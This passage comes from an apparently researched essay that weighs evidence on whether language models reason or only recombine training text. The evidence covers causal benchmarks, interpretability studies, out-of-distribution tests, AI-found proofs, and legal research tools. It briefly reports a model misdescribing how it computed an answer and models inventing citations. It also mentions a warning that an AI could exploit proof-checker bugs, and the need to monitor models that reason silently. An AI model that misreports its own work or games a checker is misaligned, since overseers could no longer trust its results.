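| The correlation points away from the helpful change | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| One control improves the reported figure but not the real output | 72% | 78% | 72% |
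| The repair works only at a middling dose | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms the other, and there is a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Each 6% entry is one success in 18 attempts. Opus's figures come from a larger set of 60 systems of each kind. When there were two independent causes, agents rarely recommended repairs for both. In three of the subgroup problems, Opus identified exactly which units should get the treatment, but each time it left out the repair for the other cause.

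Chen and colleagues traced where each investigation stopped. In their first runs, the two GPT-6 models tested an effective control alone and in the helpful direction in nearly 90% of the systems, but they tried a complete working repair in only about half, most often because they were missing a second control or the right dose. Opus had trouble earlier, testing the effective controls in the helpful direction in only 44% of the systems. Across all the models, agents that tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time.

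A simple script repaired 51% of the systems, close to the 53% repaired by the best model, GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540 systems, the script repaired 53% and Opus 36.5%. The script takes one batch of measurements, ranks the settings by how strongly they correlate with output, tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. It had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, but it was poor at explaining causes and failed on every system with two independent causes and on every subgroup problem.

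The script has no understanding of greenhouses or causation, so a working repair in this test is weak evidence that a model understands either. The comparison also makes the models' failures look more ordinary. Many of Opus's failures came from not searching methodically through the most likely controls, which a short program can do.

### Answering a causal question and choosing one

Chen and colleagues ran a second test in which the agent receives a specific question, such as whether one variable affects another. It can still request data and experiments, but has only four turns. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the yes-or-no questions correctly in at least one set-up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 50 correctly in every set-up that gave it data, while models that had to guess without data scored around 50%, so the answers came from the evidence and not from familiar variable names.

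Success on these questions did not predict success at repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100% on the questions but almost never repaired a system. The GPT-6 models, which were the best at repairs, scored between 62% and 94% depending on the set-up. The best agents also chose well among actions when the question stated the goal. Many models, though, struggled to find an action that improved one outcome without harming another, a problem doctors face whenever a drug has side effects.

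Current models therefore have the most trouble deciding what to test and combining partial findings. They can describe many documented causes, and the best can work out an effect from data once someone has asked the right question. A model can easily solve the kidney stone problem when prompted to compare the treatments separately by stone size. An agent that receives only the overall success rates has to work out that it should ask for the stone sizes.

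Part of the difficulty is keeping track of earlier work. When Chen and colleagues let agents see their whole history instead of only their notes, GPT-6 Astra's accepted answers rose from 41% to 56%, but Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained almost nothing. Doubling the number of experiments, which the researchers tried only with Opus, raised its accepted answers from 17% to 30%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their trace can't distinguish failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search.

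Nobody has measured how well people would do on these repairs. Chen and colleagues also assigned the systems' causal roles at random, which removes the main advantage an expert has in real work. Knowing about plants, for example, does not help anyone find the fault in the greenhouse. In a real greenhouse, a grower would probably check the irrigation early, and a language model that has read about greenhouses might too.

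## What has been found inside the models

A random forest did well on CLadder without any causal reasoning, so we can learn little from a good score about how a system reached its answers. Researchers can also look inside a language model. For every token, each layer in turn computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities of the next token. If a model represents the things its text is about, the representation should show up in its activations.

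### Reading a variable, then changing it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model internally distinguishes deeds from other contracts. They run it on thousands of contracts, record the activations, and train a small separate program, called a probe, to identify the deeds using only the activations. If the probe also works on new contracts, the activations contain information about which contracts are deeds.

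The model may not use the information that a probe finds. For example, the word "deed" in the prompt leaves a trace in the activations, and a probe can detect it even if nothing later in the model depends on it. Even a network with random parameters preserves some information about its input, so researchers often run the probe on an untrained network for comparison.

The second step is therefore an experiment to test whether the model uses the representation. Researchers keep the prompt the same but alter the activations until the probe classifies the contract as ordinary, then let the model continue. If "twelve" years becomes less likely and "six" more likely, the model was using the representation. This edit is what Pearl calls an intervention, whereas the probe finds an association.

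### A board game learned from lists of moves

The first clear result of this kind came from Othello, a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player must know the colours of the discs on the board, which a list of past moves does not include.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as A4. They didn't give the model the rules or a picture of the board, or tell it that A4 is next to A5. On new games, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers retrained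 the model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

A probe could then read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%, against about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers edited the activations to flip the colour of one disc and compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, so the model could not have been recalling games with those boards, and the average with the edit was 0.06.

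Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe because a simple one got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the simple probe failed because it tested for black and white discs, while Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A simple probe for "mine" and "yours" was right 99.6% of the time, and adding a single list of numbers to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board. A failed probe is thus weak evidence that a representation is missing, because the researchers may have been looking for the wrong variable.

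"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" states that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. Othello-GPT is a counterexample if that claim is meant to cover every system trained only on sequences of forms. But Othello is a very small world with perfectly consistent rules, and the training data contained no mistakes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) got similar results after training seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral. Their work extends the finding to more models, but still only for Othello.

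Othello-GPT doesn't always compute the complete board before it identifies legal moves, either. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to identify them. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves in these positions, which suggests that it combines the board with simpler rules.

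### Tracing a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the same logic to a language model the public was using, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then the company's lightweight model. A single artificial neuron is hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, gets around this with a "replacement model", which swaps some of the original network for parts that are easier to interpret. In the Haiku study these parts were 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

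In one example, the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The trace showed two routes to this answer. One was a shortcut that linked Dallas directly to Austin. In the other, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which the shortcut could not have produced.

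Haiku also prepared some words well before it wrote them. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them, the last word changed to "habit", and the words leading up to it changed too. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Still, a model that outputs one token at a time can evidently compute something about a token several words ahead.

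Another feature, which helps Haiku add numbers ending in 6 and 9, was also active in the middle of an academic reference. The model was predicting the year of the journal's volume 36, which appeared in 1995, by combining the volume number with the journal's founding date. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Someone who saw only the reference would probably have assumed the model had memorised it.

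In an example closer to professional work, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku's answer was disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a competing diagnosis of gallbladder or bile duct disease. This was a textbook case. In a harder one about possible heart disease, the researchers could not tell whether the model was really weighing the two likely diagnoses.

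The traces also give a reason not to trust a model's account of its own work. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by roughly estimating the total and separately working out that the last digit is 5. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. A doctor who asks a model to explain a diagnosis may get a good description of how doctors reason, whether or not the model reached its answer that way.

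### Familiar names

Kalai and colleagues explain mathematically why a pretrained model guesses. The Haiku study found part of the mechanism that stops a post-trained model from guessing, and one way that mechanism can fail.

When a person asks Haiku a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Michael Batkin is a name unfamiliar to the model, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologises and declines to answer. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

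A familiar name can suppress the "can't answer" features even when the model doesn't know the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous one that he did not write. Some features for familiar names and known answers were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The unmodified model also declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

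If current models work in a similar way, they should be especially prone to inventing answers to obscure questions about a well-known judge, drug or company. This is a plausible guess based on a few prompts, not a measured rate. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal range, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They acknowledge that they have found only part of the mechanism.

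The published examples are also a selected sample, drawn from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation. Even in those cases, the replacement model only approximates the original, and the traces don't explain why the model draws on some earlier words and not others. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how often the model uses a sound one.

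### Good directions from a bad map

A model can predict the next step very well without tracking what that step depends on. Imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for stricter tests. They trained transformers on routes between Manhattan intersections, written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The models' preferred next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

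The stricter test checks whether a model accepts the same onward routes after two different routes to the same corner, when the destination is also the same. A model with a correct map should, because the streets available from a corner don't depend on how a driver reached it. A perfect map scores 1 on this test. The shortest-route model scored 0.10, and a third model, trained on random wanderings, scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the third model's routes, some streets ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Detours also exposed the flaws in the shortest-route model's map. Replacing just 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

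Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers for the two sets about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 on the same kind of test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

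Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged the conclusion about the map in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026). They looked inside the random-wandering model and found an accurate record of intersections and the streets between them. In 200 tests, they edited the model's activations to place the taxi at a different corner, one turn from its destination. The model chose the correct turn for the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit.

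According to the researchers, this model has a good internal map but usually goes wrong by losing track of its position. It has to represent thousands of intersections in a limited space, so the representations overlap. When a trip has already been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens. Another corner's representation can then take over, and the model picks a turn that is legal at that corner but not at the true one. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. It raised success under frequent forced detours only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of position does not explain every failure.

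The defence does not apply to the other two models. The table combines both groups' results. The second column gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the activations at least 90% of the time. The last column gives the results of their version of the detour test, which forced three-quarters of the turns until the model had just enough moves left to reach its destination.

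| Training routes | Identifiable intersections | Same-continuations score | Trips completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 13% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 17% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Random wanderings | 99.6% | 0.50 | 63% |

The probes used by Vafa and colleagues had correctly identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time for all three models. The two groups counted differently, and busy intersections may have raised the earlier figure. Either way, the model best at finding shortest routes had a much poorer map than the one trained on random walks. Its training did little to reward learning streets that good routes avoid.

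A model can give a wrong answer because its internal information is wrong or because it misuses correct information. The difference matters less to the user, who is misled either way, than to whoever has to repair the system. If a legal model applied the rule for deeds to an ordinary contract because it had lost track of which document it was reading, more training on the law would not help.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

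Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipse and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect.

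They then gave the model additional training to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to find a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the formula that best fitted the model's answers was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. Each of the five samples produced a different formula, and none was close to Newton's. A simple program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

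The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and a few values of the force, and asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor, although these models had been trained on a great deal of physics. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and they tested only five solar systems, so the results are weak evidence that the models could not apply a law they had learned.

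Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit model's failure partly to the way its coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. The model never fully learned which positions were close together, and without accurate distances it could not compute gravity. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Their transformer represented the ellipse, as Kepler had, when given a long record of past positions, but represented the gravitational force when given only the most recent ones.

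A transformer can therefore learn Newton's law from orbits. But the researchers already knew that a planet's next position depends only on its recent ones, and they built that into the design, which made the task much easier than finding a law that nobody knows. The result also means that one cannot tell from accurate predictions alone which of the two models a system has learned.

Vafa and colleagues' further tests on Othello provide a good example of a partial model. When they trained Othello models to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. The models had learned enough about the board for their original training task. That knowledge also helped with other tasks. A transformer already trained on Othello could tell which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

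### How much remains unexplained

A system trained to predict sequences can have a model of what they describe, so the strong form of the recombination claim is false. But a given language model may represent contract law or kidney disease poorly. Training favours whatever representation helps with the training task, and that representation may be complete or only detailed enough for the task. The Texas features found in Haiku are not evidence of how it handles limitation periods, which someone would have to examine separately.

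Nobody can yet examine everything a large model does in this way. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted its focus to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

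Newer tools read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results with one that more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as Texas when the model works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to develop ways of monitoring models through their activations, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

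## How models do on problems unlike their training text

Researchers can examine only a little of what happens inside a large model, but they can test it on problems they choose. If a model only recombines its training text, it should do badly when researchers change the surface details of a familiar problem without changing the problem itself, and it should fail on problems for which nobody has written down a solution. At first, tests that changed surface details supported the critics.

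### Common and rare versions of one task

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "stay" becomes "uvca", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "fgnl". Anyone who can undo one shift can undo any other. On the web, though, three shifts are much more common than the rest: 1, the obvious choice for an illustration; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, a convention on online message boards.

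In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet by 1 to 25 places, and told it the shift. It got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Some of its wrong answers were fluent. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", shifted by 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

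Other tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | from first letters | 76% | from second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | ascending order | 82% | descending order | 80% |

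The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one is not a standard conversion. Sorting numbers serves as a control for sorting words. Alphabetical order is mentioned in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. If sorting backwards were harder in itself, GPT-4 should have had the same trouble with numbers, but it did not.

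GPT-4 also did better when the answer was more probable. It decoded 51% of messages when the hidden sentence was ordinary English and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A program that shifts letters one at a time would do equally well on both.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on an early version of o1. The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared, and o1 formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy. The gap returned on harder items, such as lists in which every word began with "i". o1 also decoded 92% of the most probable sentences but only 47% of the least probable, and it used more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. So training for reasoning made o1 much better at unfamiliar tasks, but its accuracy still depended partly on how familiar the text was.

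### Kiwis and towers

Apple researchers ran the best-known tests of models on altered school mathematics problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made controlled changes to problems from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000, and models' scores fell. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes one of the altered problems in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

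Some schoolchildren would also subtract the five, since teachers usually mention a number for a reason. The result shows that the models were easy to distract, which is a real weakness in any reader of a case file. But it is less clear evidence of recombination than the cipher results. Melanie Mitchell's essay has a clearer example of memorised answers. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

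Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), caused a bigger argument. It gave reasoning models puzzles that the researchers could make steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

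Critics objected to Apple's scoring. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a ten-disk solution needs more than 10,000 tokens, and that models often cut the list short with a remark about not making it too long. The same models could write a short program that solves the puzzle at any size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a clearer error in another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river. Some versions had no solution, and Apple marked the models wrong for not finding one.

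Apple's team then restricted its analysis of the river puzzle to smaller groups, and the models still failed early. It reported the same pattern in a checkers puzzle that needs fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with room for 30,000 tokens. No answer ran out of space, so a hard token limit was not the main reason for failure, which somewhat weakens the objection about output length.

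The puzzle study tells us little about whether models only recombine their training text. The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi is widely available online, so a system that was good only at familiar problems should have done well. The models failed because they could not carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Most people would also lose their place, and would sensibly write a program instead.

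All the models in these tests are now more than a year old. The cipher scores come from GPT-4 and o1, so they are not a reliable measure of how often a model in use today fails. Some dependence on familiar wording persisted into 2026, at least in small open models, whose scores on causal questions fell when Yu and Zhou replaced the variables' names.

### Languages invented for the test

While the first test disguised a familiar problem, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write in invented languages, given only descriptions and no examples. The correct output looks nothing like ordinary text, so a model that only follows surface patterns should drift back to English. The researchers ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo-2, a version of Llama 3 with pretraining only, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning.

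One set of prompts used letter pairs that are rare in English. The researchers asked for an ordinary story, then for an ordinary story after showing the model a list of the pairs, and then for a story in a language built from those pairs. If models merely echoed their prompts, the second and third requests should have given similar results. The table shows the median share of rare pairs in the stories, after the researchers had removed stray comments:

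| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs shown | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |

Telling the models to use the pairs had a very large effect, compared with a small one from only showing them the pairs. Llama 3 hardly used the pairs under any instruction.

A harder task was to translate between two invented systems. In the first, verbs end in -qw for the past, -jx for the present and -kz for the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. The model also has to obey about a dozen other rules on word order, possession and family relations. Every model came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, which is a low bar. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched the answer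 key exactly. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

Models did much worse on a version written mostly in digits and punctuation, in which the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning had the highest median similarity, 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o came second with 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama 3 scored 0.

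The experiments are good evidence against what Zimmerman and colleagues call the strong parrot hypothesis, that a model's behaviour depends only on which symbols tend to occur together. That hypothesis is easy to refute, and they do not claim that the models reason or understand as people do. They conclude that models are not stochastic parrots "but they can act like them". The collapse on digits and punctuation fits McCoy and colleagues' results well, since the models could apply a new rule but did so much less reliably when the correct output looked strange.

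### Theorems that nobody had proved

When a model solves a famous open problem, it is hard to argue that something close to the solution was in its training data, because thousands of mathematicians have looked for one and not found it. A critic can always suspect this with other test questions.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others, one would expect about 78,600 primes below a million. The true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the difference between the expected and true counts below x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

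On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, and not a weaker one that resembled it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

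The choice of checkers matters. On the day of the release, Aaronson (2026), in the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warned that Lean has had bugs that let people "prove" that 0 = 1, and that an AI might exploit such a bug. Two of the checkers that accepted the proof come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that further checks at the University of Waterloo found that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. He later confirmed a shortened version of 76,000 lines.

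A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had built a good deal of theory. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables. With n variables there are 2^n sets of answers, and according to the hypothesis, no method could avoid exponential growth of this kind. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that the company's own AI had found. OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This example is especially awkward for the recombination claim because researchers had treated the hypothesis as a reasonable assumption in the literature, so a system that repeated what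 its training text made likely would have continued to treat it as true.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, even though a computer can search for counterexamples by trying a great many candidates.

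The people involved deserve varying amounts of the credit. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude far outpaced him near the end, according to his account in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The research group Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI, and it excluded one result because the human authors could not say where their own reasoning stopped. Of the two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Anthropic's is a clearer case, because the company says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal model found the central algorithm with no human input.

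### What the checker filtered out

A published proof has already been checked, so it shows that the system can produce a correct solution where none existed, but very little about how often its first attempt is right. Suppose a model wrote the 76,000-line proof in one go and each line had a 99% chance of being correct. The chance of a proof without errors would be about 1 in 10^332. With a checker that rejects bad lines and lets the model try again, the same model could produce a correct proof. The finished proof would look identical if each line had only a 90% chance of being correct on the first try.

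OpenAI's first mass release of mathematics papers leaves out what the model produced for most of the problems it was given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, which it had selected from about 4,000 that it posed to the model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems posed. That success rate is astonishing for research mathematics but very low for a system whose answers someone means to use unchecked. On the other 3,600 or so problems, the model might have reported that it found no solution, or it might have written thousands of convincing but false proofs.

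Checking made a visible difference even within the release. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another fourteen, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. By late November, Aaronson wrote, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had not held up. Few documents that lawyers or doctors handle could ever come with such a certificate.

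A certificate can also make mathematicians certain that the theorem is true well before any of them can explain why. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was closer to 60,000. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove in ordinary mathematical language.

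### New combinations

Some of the new proofs recombine existing ideas. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. He also repeated an old saying that each mathematician has only a few tricks and uses them again and again. If that is recombination, then a lot of good mathematics is done the same way, and calling a system a recombiner does not set a low limit on what it can do.

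Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who argued, less than a week after the proof, that AI lacks real creativity because it has never posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström treats this as moving the goalposts, which it is if the argument is meant to show that models are parrots. The observation may still have some merit, although hardly any human professional has posed a question that good either. In Chen and colleagues' simulated repairs, models were much better at answering a causal question than at working out which one to ask.

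Bender answers the novelty objection by saying that the word "stochastic" already allows for new sequences. She is right about new sentences, but choosing words by rolling dice would also produce them, and nearly all would be nonsense. The Riemann proof is both new and correct over tens of thousands of lines, and randomness doesn't explain its correctness. The checker doesn't explain it either, because it can only reject steps, and something had to propose correct ones often enough for the search to finish.

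The metaphor is therefore compatible with this evidence only if "stochastic parrot" means no more than software that draws tokens from a probability distribution. That description is true of a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis and of one that outputs gibberish, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Under the 2021 definition, the model also stitches forms together haphazardly. This implies that it would fail where there was no solution to imitate, which has turned out to be wrong.

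One narrower prediction has done better, though it is based more on how models are trained than on the comparison with parrots. McCoy and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict text will be less accurate when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the task is no harder. This was true of GPT-4 and o1, and roughly true of the models that had to write in digits and punctuation. It is not yet known how strongly it holds for the models of late 2026. A solicitor could encounter the problem when a contract departs from a common term. Most English contracts carry the six-year time limit, which appears very often in training text. If a clause on page 40 sets a limit of fourteen months instead, almost no training text contains the correct answer.

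## Tests on legal, medical and office work

Researchers test models on professional tasks larger than spotting an unusual time limit in a long document. The model does the task alone, and the researchers compare its result with a professional's work or an agreed answer. Legal research suits this kind of test because a marker can look up every case an answer relies on.

### Real cases and wrong answers

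Publishers marketed AI research tools to lawyers as a fix for invented court cases. The tools retrieve judgments and statutes from the publisher's own database. LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters claimed its approach avoided hallucinations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) ran the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, committing to a method before they collected data. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, hallucinated more often. An earlier study had found rates of 58% to 82% for general chatbots on legal questions, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Because the studies were separate, comparing their rates gives only a rough idea of how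 much access to legal databases helped.

As the Limitation Act example showed, a model with access to real sources can still get the law wrong (a false statement) or cite a source that doesn't support what it says (a false citation). Using a database of judgments ensures that a cited judgment exists, but not that it supports the claim. A research tool might make both errors at once by telling a solicitor that a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit without giving reasons, and citing a real judgment that decided the opposite.

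A promise that citations are real is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a solicitor can expose an invented case in a minute by searching for its name, but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't support the advice. The 2024 rates are too old to describe the products on sale now, but the distinction between invented citations and real ones that don't support the advice still applies to them.

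### A comparison with practising lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared four of them with lawyers in 2025 for its *VLAIR* report on legal research. The products were ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. American law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith wrote 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. Lawyers from a US firm answered the questions within two weeks, using any research resource except generative AI.

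Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and suitability for a client 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers who wrote answers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products averaged 79% to 81% and the lawyers 71%, according to Xira.

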